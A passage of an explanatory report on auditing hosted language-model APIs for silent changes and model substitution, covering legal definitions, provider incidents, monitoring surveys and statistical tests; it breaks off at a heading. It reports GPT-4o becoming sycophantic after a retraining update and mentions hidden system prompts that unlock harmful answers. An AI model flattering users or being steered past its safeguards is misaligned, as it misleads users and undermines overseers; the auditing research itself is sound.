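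At the other end, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's identity as its family and number of parameters. Under this definition, a provider that converts a 16-bit model to 8 or 4 bits has not substituted anything. Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose that an outside auditor check a provider's claim, with the provider's cooperation, using a watermark in the short summary of its reasoning that a model publishes with each answer. They also test whether the watermark reveals lower precision, but report this as a separate diagnostic. The definition suits a product that customers choose by family and size, but it leaves out much that customers might care about, since two successive releases of the same size from one family would apparently share an identity.

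Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead list legitimate ways to deploy a model $M$ as a set $\mathcal{C}$, with various temperatures, cutoffs, repetition penalties, default system prompts and levels of precision. They count an endpoint as honest if $M$, deployed in at least one of these ways, could have generated its answers. Their test therefore compares answers with the whole set rather than with a single reference. For their evaluation, they class 26 endpoints as "plain honest" because these advertise 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point weights or state no precision, document no system prompt of their own, and apply the caller's temperature setting. Ten others are "special" because they serve 4-bit floating-point (FP4) weights, document adding their own system prompt, or ignore the caller's temperature setting.

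The boundary between plain and special is not clear-cut. The set $\mathcal{C}$ includes a version of the model with 4-bit integer weights, so Mei and colleagues treat some 4-bit precision as legitimate. The test results don't match the classification either. An endpoint that added its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed 79% of audits based on short answers and 99% of those based on long ones. The three FP4 endpoints for the same model almost never failed, so anyone who read only the test results would have counted them among the honest hosts.

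Chauvin and colleagues use a test that does not distinguish between causes of a change. They want providers to disclose every systematic change that affects the outputs, because any such change can harm reproducibility.

| Difference from the reference | Cai and colleagues | Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Chauvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another family or size | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution | Disclose |
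| Previous release, same size | Not listed | Apparently the same identity | Substitution | Disclose |
| 8-bit weights | Substitution | Same identity | Honest | Disclose |
| 4-bit weights | Substitution | Same identity | Set apart if FP4 | Disclose |
| Host's own system prompt | Not listed, but would fail the formal test | Not part of identity | Set apart if the host documents it | Disclose |

These groups disagree mostly because they have different purposes. Cai and colleagues are concerned with customers who don't get what they paid for, Mei and colleagues with hosts that quietly send some requests to a cheaper model, and Chauvin and colleagues with research and software that depend on a model not changing. A count of hosts that "substitute" models will be much higher under the first definition than under the second, even for the same hosts on the same day.

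### Does every difference count?

The exact-replication researcher in the example has a problem because a hosted model is hardly ever the same system twice. Cai and colleagues tried something close to this researcher's test. They sent 100 queries to various API services, using greedy decoding, and compared the outputs with those of the same models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, run on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of rounding on the chips and differences in the providers' software. Requiring an exact match therefore can't identify dishonest providers, because honest ones fail the test too.

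Even a much looser standard can flag an honest provider. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties and similar settings from their list of legitimate deployments, their test flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's developer in 27% of audits with short answers. The developer applies such a penalty by default. With those settings back on the list, the highest flag rate for any plain honest Qwen endpoint in these audits was 3.5%.

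Two-sample tests address part of the objection by comparing distributions instead of individual answers. Ordinary variation between identical requests then doesn't count as a difference, so a system can count as the same from one day to the next. This standard is still demanding. If a provider moves half its traffic to another kind of chip, the distribution may change very slightly, and a verifier who collects enough answers could detect the change.

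A better reply is that a difference has to be material to the claim. A difference is material to a claim $\varphi$ if it changes whether $\varphi$ is true, so the claim sets the threshold that Ristea and Mavroudis leave open. In the example, the new hardware is material to the researcher's claim but not to the auditor's.

Whether quantization counts as substitution depends on the claim being checked, as benchmark scores from Cai and colleagues show. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3 70B averaged 88.4% in its original form and 87.5% at 8 bits, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On MATH, which is much harder, Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. Someone who relies on the larger model for simple arithmetic therefore has little reason to object to 8-bit precision, while someone who published a MATH score for the smaller model has good reason to object.

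Materiality has its own difficulties, and the most serious concerns rare behaviour. Suppose a safety team has established that a model gives dangerous instructions in no more than one conversation in 100,000, and an update raises the rate to one in 10,000. The behaviour the team cares about is now at least ten times as common, but a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no case of it, and ordinary benchmark scores might not change. If a verifier found no material difference, it would be because the test was too weak to detect it.

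A provider also can't judge alone whether a change is material, because it doesn't know which claims its customers, auditors and researchers rely on. They can't judge it alone either, because they don't know what the provider changed. Some of the relevant claims don't exist yet, because people reuse old results for purposes that the original researchers never considered.

This is the best argument for the disclosure that Chauvin and colleagues ask for. Their proposal works better as a rule about what providers should report than as a definition of when two models are the same. A provider can announce that it has moved to new chips without conceding that the model is new, and each verifier can then decide whether to test again. Large providers change things so often that notices saying only that something had changed would soon be useless. Notices that named the changed component would be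 more helpful. In the example, the auditor could probably ignore the new hardware but would certainly want to repeat the test after the new system prompt.

### Substantial modification in law

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both rely on the idea of substantial modification to determine when a changed system needs fresh scrutiny, but they apply it to different systems and attach different duties to it.

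The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company responsible for such a system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The Act calls this company the provider, whether or not it runs the underlying model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how the Act treats later changes. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

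This definition combines both relations. Compliance with the requirements is a claim $\varphi$, and a change that affects it makes the system different, as it would for a verifier. But changes that the provider planned for are exempt, and the provider writes the plan. CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a "strategic choice" for providers. In one of its examples, a vendor of recruitment software replaces its underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the product's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. Two vendors could therefore make the same replacement, and only the one with the narrower plan would have a new system. Even with a plan, a change that goes beyond the limits of the original risk assessment can still count as a substantial modification.

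The Act's explanatory text is broader than the definition in one respect. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. So changes to the serving setup can matter as well as changes to the weights. For systems that keep learning after release, *Recital 128* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and had assessed at the start.

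A hospital example from CERRE closely resembles the disagreement between provider and verifier. A vendor updates software that estimates surgical risk, following a change plan it declared beforehand. The update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. Two other systems in the hospital use those estimates as input, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set alarm thresholds on the ward, and their makers validated them on the old estimates. They may now perform worse, although nobody has changed them. The hospital as a whole may therefore be a different system, even though the vendor still has the same one.

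The European test has no assessed baseline against which to measure changes in most models behind an API because, as CERRE points out, general-purpose systems generally have no initial conformity assessment. A company that builds a CV filter on such a model becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it. It must then keep track of changes to a model that someone else runs. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law.

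SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Ristea and Mavroudis say it requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a more specific duty to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the same trigger. Unlike the European test, this trigger doesn't need an initial assessment as a baseline, so it applies directly to general-purpose models.

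Under both laws, the company that made the change is the first to judge whether it was substantial. European authorities can step in later. On the related question of whether a system is high-risk, CERRE notes that a market surveillance authority can challenge the provider's classification. In California, large developers must write and publish their own risk-management frameworks, including how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations. An earlier draft, preserved in the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had followed their own safety protocols, but the summary of the enacted law contains no such requirement. If a developer decides that a fine-tuned version is not substantially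 modified, it does not have to publish a new transparency report, and outsiders may be able to detect the change only from the model's answers.

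## How often do served models change when no one is hiding it?

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. They found that an endpoint changed a little less than once a year on average, counting only abrupt and fairly large changes. The causes of incidental change range from a chip that rounds numbers differently to a host that answers requests for an old model with a new one.

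### Arithmetic, hardware and software

The shallowest changes affect only the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can alter the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Serving software processes requests together in batches, and it often adds in a different order when the batch size changes. The same batch on the same chip usually gives the same result, but callers can't choose whose requests share their batch.

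Batching makes logprobs fluctuate around an average, but new chips or serving software can move the average itself. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the first tokens of the answers with those of earlier answers. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

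Some hosts are much steadier than others. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that served the same version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Nearly every check of the host DeepInfra triggered a change alert, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. A host that spreads requests over mixed hardware can look different at every check even if the mixture stays much the same, so the alerts don't mean that DeepInfra kept installing new systems.

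### Three bugs at Anthropic

Three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, and Anthropic later published the details of each. The longest-running bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from August 5 until Anthropic started deploying a fix on September 4. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below one request in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI.

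On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured the servers that ran Claude on Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some answers to questions in English had a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining bug appeared when Anthropic fixed an earlier one. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some of the steps in 32 bits, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it on August 26, 2025, when they fixed the mismatch.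 The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes that method sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code there, and later on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It also switched to an exact method of ranking tokens. The repair was also a small configuration change, since Anthropic warned that it could slightly alter which unlikely tokens the software considers.

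Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. An outside auditor would probably have done no better in early August. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests, and one odd answer in 100 is easy to dismiss. Because routing was sticky, an auditor might also have spent a whole session on working servers.

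Customers waited weeks for an explanation. A September 9 entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, gives dates for the token-ranking bug and for the misrouting, which had begun five weeks earlier. The entry doesn't mention the stray foreign words, which Anthropic explained in the postmortem eight days later.

### Prompts and product settings

A system prompt is easy to change because it is plain text and takes effect without retraining. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI and its staff blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the other. If an employee changes a prompt without permission, the company may not know at first, and could sincerely but wrongly assure a customer that the system is the same.

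The program around a model can also change how well it works. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code worse while the API was unaffected:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change inside the program and reversed it on April 7 after complaints.
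- On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumed a session after an hour's idleness. The program was supposed to discard old reasoning once, to save money, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude carried on with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps.
- On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations then included one on which Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

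A verifier who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in those weeks could have correctly reported that nothing was wrong, even though people using the same model in Claude Code had a worse system.

User complaints cannot always be traced to one clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers investigated whether their programming agent, Codex, had got worse and found no single large fault. They blamed a combination of smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged.

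### Retraining GPT-4o

Retraining changes the weights themselves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, roughly one every ten weeks. All focused on personality and helpfulness.

The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn high rewards, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

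The usual evaluations looked good before launch, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). OpenAI launched the update based on the user data and didn't announce it in advance, because it expected the difference to be subtle.

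OpenAI rolled the update out on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT served the old model, a new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI describes an update to ChatGPT and mentions no change to dated API snapshots. The episode casts doubt on researchers' findings from ChatGPT that week, but not obviously on findings from a snapshot such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

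### Redirecting an old name

A provider can also keep a name and replace the whole model behind it. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, does this under a published policy, *Deprecations*. The policy distinguishes an upgrade, which continues the same line of models with targeted improvements, from a new model. Together sends requests for the old name to an upgrade after three days' notice. For a new model, it gives customers two weeks to switch instead of redirecting them, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". A release counts as new if, for example, it costs over 10% more, behaves very differently, or adds images to a model that handled only text.

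Together AI's changelog lists six redirects between December 17, 2025 and January 29, 2026. In December, Together redirected `DeepSeek-V3` to `DeepSeek-V3-0324`, and in January it redirected `DeepSeek-V3-0324` to `DeepSeek-V3.1`. Together now lists `DeepSeek-V3` as redirecting to `DeepSeek-V3.1` too, so a program that kept requesting `DeepSeek-V3` would apparently have been served by three models in turn.

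On January 29, Together redirected `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512` and called this a "same-lineage" upgrade. That is hard to reconcile with Together's own policy, because the new model has twice as many weights, judging by their names, and NVIDIA's *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512* (2025) describes it as having vision capabilities, whereas the old model handled only text. This was still an incidental change and not a substitution, since Together announced the redirect and treated the two models as the same line. Less than four weeks later, Together withdrew the Ministral model too.

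OpenAI reroutes suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, based on the user as well as the request. At first it applied the checks to whole accounts, so two developers could send the same request under the same model name and get answers from different models. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can flag legitimate work, and users could regain the stronger model by joining a program for trusted users. Early on, only a test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice when a request was rerouted.

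### Hourly monitoring with logprobs

Providers tend to publish detailed accounts only of changes that caused problems. To look for other changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months, requesting one output token with its logprobs. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24 by computing $S$, the mean absolute difference between the tokens' average logprobs.

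The method was very sensitive in laboratory tests. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. On average, an altered copy scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, and the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a 100-question algebra test.

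For real endpoints they used a much less sensitive rule, because they couldn't check whether a suspected change was real. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. When $S$ is 1, the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Lowering the logit of "Hello" by 0.05, as in the earlier example, gives an $S$ of roughly 0.03, so it would not count. The survey therefore probably missed many small changes.

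It found 37 suspected changes:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring, all endpoints combined | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
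| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

The changes occurred at 29 endpoints, so most endpoints had none. Two of the changes appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which leaves 35 separate events. One event, at a Chutes endpoint, apparently left the model itself unchanged. The probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

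Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, which Chauvin and colleagues consider notable because people might expect a model with public weights to be more stable. Much of that high count is due to the sample, since open-weight models made up about three-quarters of the monitoring time, assuming the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served proprietary models. For the same monitoring time, open-weight models still changed roughly four times as often as proprietary ones, although three proprietary changes are too few for a precise comparison. A host can change its copy of public weights, their precision or the software that runs them.

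In June and July 2025, the team asked some of the providers about changes it had detected. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Near-tied tokens

Many endpoints return no logprobs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a method called B3IT that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest first token of the answer. If one of the two leads by $\delta$ in its logit, and no other token is close, the model chooses it with probability

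$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens are exactly tied, and then a small change to the model puts one ahead by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of responses to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a few responses are enough. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that if two or more tokens tie for first place, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit relative to the noise as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, the signal vanishes, because a small change leaves the same token in front.

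Models compute logits at limited precision, so exact ties are common, though they would almost never happen if logits could take any value. When tokens have nearly equal logits, noise from the servers determines which one the model outputs. To find prompts where this happens, the researchers sent very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

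They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually with five prompts per endpoint. Every day they collected three new answers to each prompt and compared them with 50 earlier ones. They counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the old pattern for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four. Eight endpoints changed by this standard.

One of the eight was Together's redirect of Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B, which the changelog confirms. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these hosts may have made the same swap that Together made on January 23, but Together's changelog is weak evidence about other companies' servers. The other five changes have no known cause.

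Eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey. This doesn't show that providers had started changing their systems more often, because the surveys covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, and with only eight events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one to five a year.

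### 129 fingerprints and no detected change

OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` codes suggest a far higher rate. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They kept the prompt, account, seed and settings the same, including a temperature of 0, so differences between codes had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Distinct codes | Share of the most common code |
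|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

The codes follow a pattern that seems to reflect both the model version and details of how OpenAI serves it. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 codes with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, as expected if OpenAI was sending requests for the alias to that snapshot. No two dated snapshots shared a code, though they probably would have shared some if the codes identified only a server or a software release.

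Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, even for a dated snapshot. A verifier who recorded the most common code for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` would have seen a different one about nine times out of ten. It is unclear whether the system changed in any way that matters, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. A new value could reflect new weights or just a new build number.

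In the logprob survey, Chauvin and colleagues found no change on `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` between June and December 2025. The two results cover different periods, so OpenAI could have started changing its systems more often in 2026. But the results would be compatible even for the same months. If OpenAI spreads requests over dozens of slightly different configurations in steady proportions, the code varies from one request to the next while the average logprobs stay the same. The survey's threshold would also have excluded any small lasting shift, and its single prompt could have missed a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests.

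The survey is good evidence that OpenAI made no abrupt, large change to how that snapshot answered the prompt "x". It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's usual rate of change, because with no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

Comparing logprobs and codes from the same responses would answer the question more directly. If average logprobs differed between codes by more than chance, at least some of the 129 codes would correspond to real differences in output, and the size of those differences would help a verifier judge whether they were material. Neither paper reports this comparison, and OpenAI's newer Responses API does not return the code.

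## How is substitution detected, and what have audits found?

Hourly monitoring compares an endpoint with its own past, so a host that has served the wrong model since its first day looks stable. To catch substitution, a verifier needs reference answers from the model the host claims to serve. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can generate them by running the published weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, they have to come from the developer's own API or from a partner the verifier trusts.

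### Questions, classifiers and benchmarks

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to several open-weight models, 500 times each, and the answers gave only the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. A system prompt can also change the answers. When the researchers used one to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models generally answered that they were, though some occasionally contradicted the prompt.

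Another approach is to train a classifier, a second model that learns to recognise the first one's style. Earlier classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tested this approach on 8-bit copies of four models, training each classifier on 10,000 texts from the original model and 10,000 from the copy. None of the 32 combinations of copy and classifier exceeded 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

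Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, none of the five models tested lost more than half a point when quantized to 8 bits. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored higher than the original, 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also attribute a low score to that setting.

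Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence that software alone can give. Many APIs don't return them, so most researchers studying substitution have tried to extract more evidence from the text.

### Model equality testing

Model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no classifier. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which the two answers have the same token, or the same character if the API returns plain text. The verifier then works out how alike the answers are within the reference batch, within the API batch, and across the two batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, an answer resembles those in the other batch as much as those in its own. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any departure from this:

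$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the reference $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from the API $Q$. Suppose the reference answers a prompt "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, while the API answers "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. Two reference answers agree 68% of the time, two API answers agree 52% of the time, and a reference answer and an API answer agree 56% of the time. The squared discrepancy is $0.68+0.52-2\times0.56=0.08$. It would be zero if the API also answered "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time.

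To allow for chance, the verifier draws both batches from the reference 1,000 times and calculates the discrepancy each time. The test rejects equality if the API's discrepancy exceeds at least 95% of these values.

In simulations, the test detected every swap between models from different families and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also flagged a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B more than half the time after just one pass through 1,000 programming examples, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages unrelated to programming.

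Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at 16 bits, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Eight of the 11 failed on Wikipedia passages. The other three failed only on programming problems or general instructions, so an audit using only Wikipedia would have missed them.

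Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could explain as well as a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. One was Together AI, which said that it quantized models, yet all its endpoints passed. Either the endpoints in the audit were not quantized or the test missed a change that the host had openly declared. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper says the team didn't share its results with any audited provider before publication.)

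The audit is now mainly of historical interest because hosts have replaced the models, and in August 2024 Anyscale retired the endpoints in the study. But it showed that an outsider could run such a test for less than a dollar.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing asks each prompt about ten times, and a provider could learn to recognise that pattern. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, instead send the API each prompt only once, and their prompts are ordinary questions from real users. Zhu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It works as follows:

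1. The verifier sends a prompt once to the API and 100 times to a local copy of the named model.
2. The verifier scores all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every possible next token from likeliest to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
3. The verifier finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones.
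4. The verifier repeats this for 100 prompts and checks whether the positions are evenly spread.

If the API's answer to prompt $i$ has score $s_i$, and the $m$ local answers have scores $s_{i1},\dots,s_{im}$, its position is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\cdot\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 83 of the 100 local ones and ties with 4 gets a position somewhere between 0.83 and 0.87.

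If the API runs the named model, its answer is in effect a 101st draw from the same source, and it is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose tokens that the local copy considers unlikely, which pushes its answers towards 1. A model with a lower temperature plays safe, and its answers drift towards 0. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the positions are once the verifier has put them in order, $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$:

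$$\omega^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With only four prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost evenly spread and give a test statistic of 0.02. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.46, so the test would reject the second set.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods using up to 100 API answers for each. They averaged each method's power over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05.

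| Change to the model | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit copy, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompt that unlocks harmful answers | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank-based test did better in most cases, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. For two of the three models, the rank-based test did no better than random flagging.

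Tests that compare text position by position can also flag an endpoint for trivial reasons. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on an API run by Hugging Face, model equality testing flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. The API had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After the researchers put the space back, model equality testing flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. By contrast, both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B on the hosts Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials.

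### Diluting the evidence

A host doesn't have to send every request to the cheaper model. In the mixture $Q_\epsilon$ that Zhang and colleagues call dilution, a share $\epsilon$ of the answers comes from the cheaper model $R$, so every difference from the genuine model $P$ is $\epsilon$ times what it would be under full substitution. The discrepancy squares those differences, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q_\epsilon)=\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

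In the yes-or-no example, suppose the cheaper model answers "Yes" 60% of the time and handles a tenth of the requests. The overall share of "Yes" falls from 80% with no substitution to 78%. The host gets 10% of the savings from a full substitution, but the squared discrepancy is only 1% as large, at 0.0008 instead of 0.08.

| Share of requests substituted | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
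| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.25% |

The noise in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the verifier needs about 100 times as many answers to detect a signal 100 times weaker. The rank-based test has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts it needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of positions and an even spread, and dilution shrinks that squared distance by the same factor of $\epsilon^2$. An audit that needs 100 answers to catch a full substitution would need about 10,000 to catch a 10% one.

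Cai and colleagues tried model equality testing on a mixture of answers from original and 8-bit versions of Llama models with 70 billion weights. When the 8-bit copy wrote 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. On smaller models, even when the substitute wrote every answer, the test detected it less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%.

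That last result is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues, who found that their test detected 8-bit copies well on the same kind of Wikipedia prompts. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, both tests mostly missed 8-bit copies of small models, which supports the more pessimistic view.

### Honest hosts that fail

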